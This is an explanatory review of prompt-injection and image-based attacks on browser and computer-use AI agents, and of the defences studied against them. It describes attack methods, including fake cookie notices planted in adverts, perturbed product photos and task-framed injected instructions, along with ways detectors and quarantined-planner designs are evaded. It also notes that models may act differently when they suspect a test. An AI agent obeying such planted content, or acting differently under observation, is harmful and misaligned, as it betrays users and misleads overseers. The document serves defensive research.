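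A misrecognition attack would work even on a model that perfectly separated instructions from data, taking facts from a picture but never obeying anything in it, because the attack only has to change those facts. A model asked to pick the blue mug is doing its job when it compares the mugs and picks the one that looks blue. Databases have the same limitation. A prepared statement, which passes a command and its data separately, stops a database from running a customer's name as a command, but the database will still store a false name.

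In Siu and colleagues' terms, an agent that buys the chipped brown mug is following an instruction from an authenticated source, the user. The purchase doesn't serve the task, so the true value of $H$ is 0, but a judge that relies on the same photo may well output 1. Siu and colleagues also offer a broader definition, in which any input that caused the action counts as an instruction, but this would cover every undoctored photo that helped the agent choose as well as the doctored one.

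The altered watch photo in the ETH Zurich shopping test and the false labels in the QuISE experiments both mislead the agent about what a picture shows. The QuISE labels are readable but contain no command. Designs that isolate perception from planning are also vulnerable, because the planner still depends on a report of what the picture shows.

### Could the agent sort the screen by source?

A screen-reading agent already has a rough boundary between the user's request, which arrives as text, and the screen, which arrives as pixels. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group behind the pop-up or phone-overlay attacks) gave six models two contradictory instructions, one as text and one as a picture of text. The models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

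The researchers turned this into a defence called Pictionary, which draws untrusted text as an image before the model reads it. They pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts and ran them on banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for tool-using agents. Pictionary cut the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

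As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, Pictionary can't protect an agent from text that is already in a screenshot. Models' tendency to follow instructions in text more often than instructions in images also seems to come from how developers train them. After the researchers fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They expect training on screen control to narrow the gap too. Some models already have almost no gap. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL complied with 48% of harmful requests in images and 49% in text, whereas GPT-4o complied with 8% in images and 36% in text.

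The software that assembles the screen could help separate its contents by source. An operating system records which program owns each window, and a browser records which domain supplied each frame. The agent's software could use these records to cut the screenshot into pieces and send each one as a separate image, with its source labeled in text. Reserved tokens would then mark the boundaries, no patch would straddle them, and a fake border would stay inside its own piece. This proposal is based on how the software works, not on experiments, and developers would still have to train models to respect the labels.

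The approach should work best where each region has a single author. An advert in a frame from another domain would get its own label, and a rule could stop anything in that frame from triggering a payment. A fake system alert on a web page would carry the page's label, showing that it didn't come from the operating system. In an email program, the software could separate the message from the buttons around it.

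Shopping pages are harder because the seller's photo, the reviews and the checkout button often all come from the shop's own domain, so the browser's records don't distinguish between them. The shop could mark which parts outsiders supplied, but a dishonest shop could mark them falsely. Even a correct label on a product photo would show only that the seller supplied it, which is also true of the harmless photos.

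## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The defences that work best against malicious written instructions keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions, but they also stop the agent from completing a large share of its ordinary tasks. Filters and extra training interfere less with those tasks, but most of those that researchers have seriously attacked have failed. Doctored product photos get past nearly every defence unless ordinary software can check the facts.

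### Detectors that inspect the page first

A detector is a separate program that inspects each page or screenshot and stops the agent if it finds something suspicious. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors on 991 pieces of malicious text and 2,022 malicious images. Most of the attacks came from studies already described (VisualWebArena-Adv, EIA, WebInject, VPI-Bench and the 2024 pop-ups). The rest came from WASP, which plants written instructions in forum posts and in issue reports on GitLab, a site for software projects.

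Many of these detectors are large models, which are slow. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a much cheaper detector that searches a screenshot for two signals. The first is unusual smoothness. At each pixel, SnapGuard measures the gradient, meaning how sharply the brightness changes there, and then calculates the variance of its size across the image:

$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla x\|\big)^2$$

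A busy page mixes flat areas with many sharp edges, so its variance is high. A large plain dialog box covers that detail and lowers the variance. Two clean images scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard flags images scoring below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of clean images. A sparse but legitimate page, such as a login form, would presumably score low too.

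The second signal is text that prompts an action. SnapGuard copies the screenshot and, in the copy, inverts every pixel brighter than 240 (out of 255), so white becomes black. Pale grey text at 235 stays the same while the white page behind it drops to 0, which makes the text easy to read. This helps less with very faint text, such as black text at 2% opacity, which flips along with the white page and still differs from it by only five levels. SnapGuard runs a text reader on both versions and searches for prompts to click, requests for passwords, invitations to follow links and commands that override the task.

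The table gives detection rates in per cent. The first two columns come from Liu and Wang's benchmark, with GPT-4o as the detector. The last column comes from Du's tests on largely the same images.

| Attack | GPT-4o, given the text | GPT-4o, given the image | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in posts (WASP) | 61 | 93 | 71 |
| Pop-ups | 1 | 75 | 70 |
| Fake adverts, messages and emails (VPI-Bench) | 55 to 96 | 94 | 81 to 82 |
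| Faint form fields with instructions (EIA) | 92 | 78 | 80 |
| Perturbed page (WebInject) | – | 0 | 53 |
| Perturbed product photo, on its own | 0 to 40 (caption only) | 3 | 75 |
| Perturbed product photo, in a screenshot | – | 0 | 13 |
| False alarms, photos | 0 (caption only) | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms, screenshots | – | 0.3 | 14 |

Detectors can find instructions that a person could read, but whether text or screenshots work better depends on the attack. GPT-4o missed almost every pop-up when given only the text, which Liu and colleagues attribute to extra wording that obscured the instruction. It caught three-quarters of them from the screenshot, where a pop-up visibly changes the page. Text detectors also caught almost none of the EIA fields and doctored captions that contained no explicit instruction.

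Perturbed images are much harder to detect. GPT-4o flagged none of the WebInject pages and almost none of the product photos. SnapGuard flagged 13% of the screenshots that contained a doctored photo and 14% of clean screenshots, so it could not tell them apart. It did much better on the photos alone, which suggests that an agent's software should check each picture separately when it can.

False alarms add up over a task. If each screenshot were independent, a 14% false alarm rate would interrupt about 95% of 20-step tasks. The real share is lower, because consecutive screenshots often show the same page, but it would still be too high for unattended work. GPT-4o's 0.3% rate would interrupt about 5% of tasks, but the model took 14.5 seconds per image, or nearly five minutes over 20 steps. SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per image, almost all of it spent reading text. Combining several detectors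 doesn't solve the problem. When Liu and Wang's group flagged an image if any one of their image detectors did, they caught 50% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean screenshots.

Detectors also learn the particular attacks they trained on. One text classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on WASP caught 90% of new WASP samples and none of the other attacks. They then rewrote the WASP text by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The 70% is higher than the 61% in the table, although both describe the original text, so the figures vary somewhat between tests.)

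### Training agents to resist

Developers can instead train the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions. The attack success rate alone can overstate how well this works because, as *RAISED* (2026) points out, a model that stops using its tools gives attackers few openings but also fails the user. Researchers therefore also need to measure how many tasks the agent finishes, both on clean pages and under attack.

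*AdvSim2Real* (2026) does this for web agents, training them against adaptive attackers in a simulation where a model generates each website's responses. Three versions of the attacker made the untrained agent fail 39.8%, 42.4% and 46.0% of the tasks it had completed on clean pages. For the trained agent, the rates were 30.6%, 39.1% and 37.2%. Training therefore lowered the failure rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, but the agent still failed about a third of the tasks it could complete on clean pages.

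Chance explains some of these losses. Across the paired runs, 29.1% went from success on the clean page to failure under attack, but 5.5% went from failure to success, which an attack would rarely cause. If chance flips outcomes equally often in both directions, it accounts for nearly a fifth of the losses. In 13.4% of the losses, the agent took exactly the same actions and only its final report changed, for example because the simulated site displayed a message that its submission had been blocked.

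Results on fixed sets of text attacks look much better. *SecPO* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against its version of Qwen3.6-27B on two agent benchmarks, compared with attack success rates of 2.2% and 4.8% for Meta SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injection. In one example, the injected instruction was close to the user's task because both concerned a patient's diagnosis. Meta SecAlign gave the plausible wrong answer the attacker wanted, and the SecPO model didn't.

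For image inputs, the clearest gains from training are the earlier results on pictures of text and on captioners, but neither was measured on an agent carrying out a task.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops older attacks may fail against an attacker who has read how it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several versions of the hostile text, scores how close each comes to success, and uses the best to propose more. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

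| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate detector | 71 |
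| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks for the same actions | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the design |

The two prompting defences let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%. SecPO's 0% was also measured on fixed attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against someone trying to break it.

Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, as RedTeamCUA's forum comments did. Repeating the user's request to the agent doesn't help much against this, because the action appears to be part of that request. Filters have a similar difficulty because a sentence about logging a calendar change looks harmless unless the filter also has the user's request, and a stricter filter would block many ordinary messages.

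These rates are for a determined attacker with time and feedback. The automated attacks could query the target many times, and those against filters received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A seller who posts one listing can't do this to a customer's agent, but could practise on a copy if the same model or filter is on sale. On a subset of the scenarios, the human attackers beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human result means that somebody among hundreds succeeded each time, not that a typical attacker would, though others can copy a trick once one person has found it.

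The attacks were all text, so they don't directly measure how well image defences work. Image defences probably do no better than text defences when the attacker has the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues consider automated attacks on text less reliable than PGD, which has broken many defences for image classifiers. They say that training image models against a fixed set of perturbations fails quickly. Researchers have achieved lasting robustness only by generating new perturbations throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they included.

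Attacks adapted to a specific defence have had mixed results. The PRAC photo attack regained most of its effectiveness against compression, while ScaleGuard still stopped most images from a scaling attack that had been briefly retrained to evade it. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard only against random noise. An attacker who knew its design could try adding texture around a pop-up or avoiding the phrases it checks for.

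### Fixing the plan before the agent looks

A developer can arrange the software so that the model choosing the actions never receives hostile instructions, rather than teaching the model to resist them. Foerster and colleagues did this for computer-use agents by adapting CaMeL, a design for text agents.

1. **Plan.** A planner model receives the request and a list of tools, but nothing from the screen. It writes a program that covers the situations it can foresee, such as a closed browser, a cookie notice or an empty results page.
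2. **Observe.** As the program runs, it sends the screenshot to a second, quarantined model with a narrow question, such as where the search box is.
3. **Verify.** Another model call compares the answer with what the plan expected and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
4. **Act.** The program follows the matching branch and carries out the click or typing written there, using the coordinates that the quarantined model supplied.

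An instruction in an advert can reach the quarantined model, but that model can only answer the question and can't add a step to the program. If the program has no step for sending email, a pop-up can't make the agent send one. This property, called control-flow integrity, doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

Plans written without seeing the screen are long. The average one was a 213-line program with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, about half of which never ran. Plans for the text agents that CaMeL originally protected averaged five tool calls. The observe-verify-act routine raised the success rate within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3% on 60 tasks that the small open model UI-TARS could complete when unprotected.

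Foerster and colleagues say the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved without protection, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent solved 28.4% of the tasks. The researchers note that software could generate several plans at once and pick the best, but they assume it would always pick correctly. Making five attempts is also a poor option when the task is to buy something.

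They also report that UI-TARS scored 29.0% on the whole benchmark with the design and 24.4% without it. But the protected agent had three attempts and the unprotected one had one. With one attempt each, the protected agent scores about 22%, slightly lower than the unprotected agent.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. An alternative that calls the planner again at every step, without showing it the screen's contents, solved about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model. With the same screen reader, GPT-5 as planner solved 12 of 17 tasks within five attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved five. Better planners should therefore let this defence solve more tasks without weakening its guarantee.

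### Steering the agent within its plan

The attacker can still show the quarantined model false content and so choose which of the planned branches the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Almost every browsing plan includes a step that finds and closes a cookie notice, so they put a fake one inside an advert. When the program looked up the notice's location, it received the advert's location and clicked there, which opened the attacker's site.

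Advertising networks usually check where an advert's link leads. The researchers got around this by linking to an ordinary site that didn't check its own adverts, where a second fake notice sent the agent on to the attacker's page. This works whenever the plan includes visits to several sites, because the program handles each cookie notice without tracking where it is in the task.

They tried two checks on the quarantined model's answers. One compares the answer with the page structure. The other does the same and also has a second vision model review the answer against the screenshot. The table shows how often each check caught the fake notice, how many of 17 harmless tasks it stopped in up to five attempts, and the cost of running those tasks with paid models.

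| Check | Fake notices caught | Harmless tasks stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $5.40 |
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | $11.57 |
| Page structure and second vision model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | $18.37 |

The researchers tested the two checks on different adverts. In a standard Google image advert, the page structure contains the word "Advertisement", which reveals the attack. An HTML5 advert lets the advertiser write its code, so the attacker can replace that label with one for a cookie notice. The second model was tested on this harder version. Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices that the checks flagged as fake. Ten attacks and 17 tasks are too few to give precise rates, but both checks missed many attacks and blocked some legitimate tasks.

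One failed attack suggests a simpler improvement, which is to narrow what plans ask for so that attackers have fewer options. When a plan asked only for elements of the type "button", the image advert didn't match, because the advertiser couldn't create a real button.

A perturbed advert got past both checks. The researchers optimised a banner on a medicines site to make UI-TARS click the link for one particular drug instead of the natural products database, and output the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The click landed on a real link elsewhere on the page, so neither the page structure nor the screenshot looked wrong. This was a single demonstration, and the attacker had UI-TARS's weights.

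Serious harm requires more from the attacker. One false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong site. An attacker can divert a payment only if the user's task already includes one, the agent is logged in, and at least two false answers agree, such as those about the recipient's field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something private and sends something out.

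Control-flow integrity does not protect a shopping agent from a doctored product photo. The agent's plan already ends in a purchase, so the photo only has to cause one false answer.

### Hiding untrusted content in variables

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible design called PRUDENTIA. The planner works step by step, but the software puts any untrusted text into a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't read without opening it. The planner can pass the unopened variable to a tool or to a quarantined model. If it opens the variable, the software marks everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and every consequential action then needs the user's approval.

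The planner can also ask the user to confirm that a variable is trustworthy before opening it, which keeps the later actions trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can either approve the email once or approve ten separate actions. PRUDENTIA chooses between these options by planning ahead, based on which tools will trigger an approval request.

On AgentDojo's office and banking tasks, PRUDENTIA finished 73.2% of tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini as the planner, and the successful tasks needed 19.2 approvals in total. An earlier design that also hid content in variables, but whose planner wasn't given the rules, finished 75.7% with 36.8 approvals. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA finished 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask for approval before every consequential action.

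In WASP's 84 cases, no attack hijacked PRUDENTIA with any of four models, while the ordinary agent followed injected instructions in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA also finished at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, probably because the injected text no longer distracted the planner.

These are the best results for any defence against written instructions, but the WASP tasks suit the design unusually well. The user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written. An agent choosing a mug has to read and compare listings. The WASP agent also worked from the accessibility tree, where the researchers could mark each post as untrusted and each button as trusted, whereas a screenshot has no such marks.

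### Confirmation and limited powers

Asking the user for approval before a consequential action catches attacks that other defences missed, but only if the user notices them. In Liao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Operator completed about four times as many attacks when the user approved every request as when the user refused them all, but no real users took part.

Frequent approval requests make careless approval more likely, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. In the WASP tests, the ordinary agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task just to comment or upvote. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people refuse every harmful request in their AgentDojo tests, so the zero attack success rate there depends on a perfectly attentive user. They reduced the number of requests, which should make that assumption more realistic, but they didn't test whether it does.

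A confirmation screen with a large picture of the item would expose many misrecognition attacks, because the user would still see the chipped brown mug. If the screen showed only the agent's description, it would repeat the agent's mistake. The picture wouldn't help if the attack only pushed the agent towards one acceptable mug over another. The software should also take the price, recipient and site from its own records rather than the page, so that the attacker can't control what the request shows. The guard against confused-deputy clicks and the checks that look at the page again before clicking follow the same principle.

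Site restrictions limit the agent to an approved list of addresses. This would block the last step of the fake cookie attack, which ends on the attacker's own page, if the software checks every page load and not only the first link. It wouldn't block an attack that finishes on an approved site, such as a purchase from the wrong seller. According to Foerster and colleagues, a tool called CeLLMate applies such rules to a browser's network requests, but desktop programs have no equivalent point where software could intercept clicks.

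Reduced privileges limit the damage from a successful attack. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't divert a transfer, and a payment card with a £15 limit caps the loss when the agent is buying a mug. Jones and colleagues advise requiring a fresh login before payment, which limits the damage in the same way. These restrictions are less convenient because the agent can do less without the user. The case for them rests on how the attacks work, not on measured attack rates.

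### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table shows how each defence performed against four kinds of attack. Figures are percentages, and "untested" means no study described here measured that combination.

| Defence | Readable instructions | Image that forces a command or click | Doctored product photo | Page that changes before the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o inspecting screenshots | Flags 75 to 94 | Flags 0 | Flags 0 to 3 | Untested |
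| SnapGuard | Flags 70 to 82 | Flags 53 | Flags 13 in screenshots, no better than on clean ones | Untested |
| JPEG compression | Little effect on text hidden by scaling | Redirected clicks fall from 45–63 to under 5, if the attacker hasn't prepared | WebMirage falls from 92 to 75, if the attacker hasn't prepared | Untested |
| Training against injection | 0 to 5 succeed on fixed attacks, 96 against Meta SecAlign after adapting | Untested on agents | Untested | Untested |
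| Fixed plan with a quarantined reader | No new actions possible, but fake cookie notices work | No new actions possible, but one redirected click worked | Untested | Untested |
| Untrusted text in variables | 0 succeed on WASP | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| User confirmation (Operator) | 8 succeed if the user always refuses, 31 if the user always agrees | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate check of price and other constraints | Untested | Untested | PriceBlind falls from 82 to 12 | Untested |
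| Checking the page again just before the click | Untested | Untested | Untested | Under 1 succeed, if the change is visible to the check |

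## How exposed are the agents people use today?

The best-protected agents now rarely follow malicious instructions written on a page, according to their developers' tests. Those tests don't include doctored images, which outside researchers can still use to mislead current models.

### Anthropic's figures for screens and browsers

Anthropic publishes test results for each new model in a document called a system card. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives prompt injection rates for agents that write code, operate a screen or work in a browser.

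The computer-use test has 14 scenarios in which the agent works through a graphical interface. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which flag anything the agent has just read that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows the results when the models reasoned at length before acting.

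| Model | Successful attempts, no probes (%) | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes (%) | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 11 of 14 | – | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 7 of 14 | 5.11 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4 of 14 | 1.46 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82 | 4 of 14 | 0.46 | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54 | 1 of 14 | 0.25 | 1 of 14 |

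The Opus 4.6 row is second-hand, from the blog Superalign, which gives Anthropic's figures as 78.6% within 200 attempts and 57.1% with safeguards. These match 11/14 and 8/14 after rounding, so the test was probably the same size. VentureBeat also reports that persistent attackers got past Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time.

The success rate per attempt therefore fell about 33-fold between February and July 2026. Changes in the attacker could explain some of the drop, since Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 months before the other models. Adding the probes helped less than switching to newer models. On Opus 4.8, the probes cut successful attempts by about a quarter, but the attacker succeeded in one more scenario with them than without them, presumably by chance.

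The browser test uses 129 scenarios with attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The agent sees each attack in a screenshot or in the page's text, and the attacker gets ten attempts per scenario. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. The protected version used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

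| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode (%) | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.08 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |

In the browser, the safeguards mattered more than the model. With auto mode, only one of 1,290 attack attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, so moving to Opus 5 could hardly improve the result. A developer who builds an agent on Opus 5 outside Anthropic's products would have to supply similar safeguards, and the 3.70% figure is a better guide to how exposed that agent is without them.

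Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios. Cowork users who don't turn on auto mode still have the probes. Anthropic tested only the unprotected model and auto mode, so the risk for these users is somewhere between the two. Anthropic doesn't report, alongside these rates, how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions.

The models' ranking changes from test to test. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in the browser but was less robust than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the computer-use test. Mythos 5 did well on the computer-use test but badly in the browser. Longer reasoning also had no consistent effect. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test.

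Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Three ways to count the same attacks

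Developers report injection results as a rate per attempt, as the share of scenarios with at least one success, or as the chance of a success within a certain number of attempts, so the same test can look reassuring or alarming depending on the measure.

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $k$ attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

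Attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, so the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break about 66% of scenarios. The attacker actually broke one of the 14, or 7%. The 0.54% rate corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time.

The formula fails because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. A user whose task resembles one of the easier scenarios is far more exposed than the average rate per attempt suggests.

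An attacker is also more likely to succeed with more attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario, and the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker would probably have succeeded in more.

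The browser and computer-use results don't show which setting is more dangerous, because the attackers and tasks were different and the size of the gap depends on the measure. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of browser attempts, about seven times the 0.54% rate for computer use. The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded was nearly equal, at 8.5% for the browser and 7.1% for computer use.

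The right measure of exposure depends on the attacker. For an attacker who can keep trying against one company's agent, it is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For someone who puts a single hostile page on the web, it is the success rate per attempt, because every agent that loads the page is another attempt. If 100,000 agents loaded the page and the attack worked on 0.2% of them, it would hijack 200.

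The choice of attacks strongly affects the measured success rate. In the RedTeamCUA follow-up test by Liao and colleagues, who are outside researchers, Opus 4.6 completed 25 of 50 attacks (50%), compared with 17.8% in Anthropic's test. But the researchers had picked those 50 attacks because they had worked well before.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows comparisons between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. In a public competition, participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical computer use. They tried to make agents do serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models.

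The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as Anthropic reports it.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
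| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison of its models with other companies', so independent confirmation would be useful. The test conditions don't obviously favour Anthropic, though. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include some. It also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but doesn't consider the result comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets.

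The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it measures how a new model handles old ones. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Anthropic's models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Adaptive attackers still succeeded in half of the computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.8.

The overall rates also combine screen-reading agents with agents that work only through text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. If that holds for other models, the overall rates understate how exposed screen-operating agents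 are.

### What OpenAI and Google say

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this statement with Anthropic's 0% attack success rate. The two are compatible because Anthropic's result covers 129 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, while OpenAI's claim covers every attack that anyone might devise. In a post on its defences, Anthropic itself calls injection one of the most significant security challenges for browser agents.

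Google similarly says in *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* that it uses several layers of defense because no detector catches every injection attempt. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planner receives them, and further checks run while the model reads. Fixed rules outside the model limit which addresses the agent can open or send information to. Another agent reviews proposed actions and should ask the user before allowing any with serious consequences. For some sensitive steps, the user takes over the browser.

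The fixed rules are the most interesting layer because they still apply after an attack has misled the model. Like other site restrictions, they don't prevent a bad purchase on a permitted site.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests auto browse, a Chrome feature in which an agent visits sites and fills in forms for the user. The agent works on thousands of imitation websites inside a sealed environment. When it types a real address, such as YouTube's, software intercepts the request and returns a generated copy. Engineers can plant an instruction in the text, an image, the labels for screen readers or the output of a tool, at any step of a task.

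Google tries to hide signs of testing from Chrome's AI agents because models sometimes behave differently when they notice a test. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026), engineers first selected the attack with an extra parameter in the page's address, which models often spotted. They now send the choice in a part of the request that the agent doesn't see. An engineer working by hand can test a few dozen attacks a day, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer. These figures don't measure how many attacks succeed.

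If a model is more cautious when it suspects a test, attack success rates measured in the lab will understate its exposure on real websites. In a separate set of behavioural tests, Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than Anthropic's other recent models did. But Anthropic doesn't know why, and when it analysed the model's internals, it found some awareness of being graded that the model didn't express.

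### What the tests leave out

Every injection test in the Opus 5 card plants an instruction for the agent to follow. Some of these instructions reach the model through a screenshot, so the tests cover visual prompt injection, but they don't include adversarial perturbations or misrecognition attacks. Google's planted images also carry instructions.

The omission follows from Anthropic's definition of prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent processes. Anthropic's probes check for instructions and its classifier checks for dangerous actions, much like WebSentinel and WebGuard, which did little to stop the WebMirage photo attack. Nobody appears to have tested auto mode against a doctored photo.

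Outside researchers have had less reassuring results when testing production models with altered images, as when Atlas recommended the candy watch. Misrecognition images had an average success rate of 66.7% across three models, including Claude Opus 5, which no attack hijacked in auto mode. The two Opus 5 tests measured different things, because the misrecognition images only had to change how a model described a picture, and no agent acted on the description.

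Outside tests of attacks that use readable instructions have also found higher success rates than the developers' own tests. One example is the GPT-5 browser agent in VPI-Bench, although that agent ran without OpenAI's product safeguards and the model dates from 2025.

Some of the developers' testing choices lead them to overstate the risk. Anthropic's attacker practises on the scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the agent's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. The browser scenarios also guarantee that the agent sees the attack.

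Other testing choices understate the exposure. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, so the results don't show what it could do after practising on Opus 5. Anthropic also issued the card before running its bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the latest model directly.

### Evidence from real use

Most public evidence about products in use comes from security researchers who attacked them and reported the results. These attacks show that the products were vulnerable when tested, but not that criminals have exploited the weaknesses.

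Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, an injected instruction on one page could make the agent read data from other websites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Browsers' same-origin policy has stopped websites from reading each other's data since 1995, but an agent can get around it because it works across all the user's open sites. For example, a hostile recipe page could instruct the agent to read the user's email, which the page can't read itself.

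Darinor concludes that the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. This is fair for an agent that can read any site and send data anywhere, but rules outside the model, like Google's, can still stop the agent from sending the data.

The security firm LayerX got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork that also worked with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In his review of Cowork, Willison objected that it isn't fair to ask ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. His objection is stronger for visual attacks, because users may see nothing suspicious.

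Criminals have manipulated agents that they were operating themselves. Mediasat reports that a group called Aur0ra repeatedly told the coding agent Cursor that its malicious operations were only a simulation. This was misuse by the agent's operator, with no image involved and nothing planted on a page by a third party.

The visual attacks on real products described so far are all demonstrations by researchers. They include Brave's faint text in Comet, Trail of Bits' shrinking images in Google's Gemini products and ETH Zurich's watch photos.

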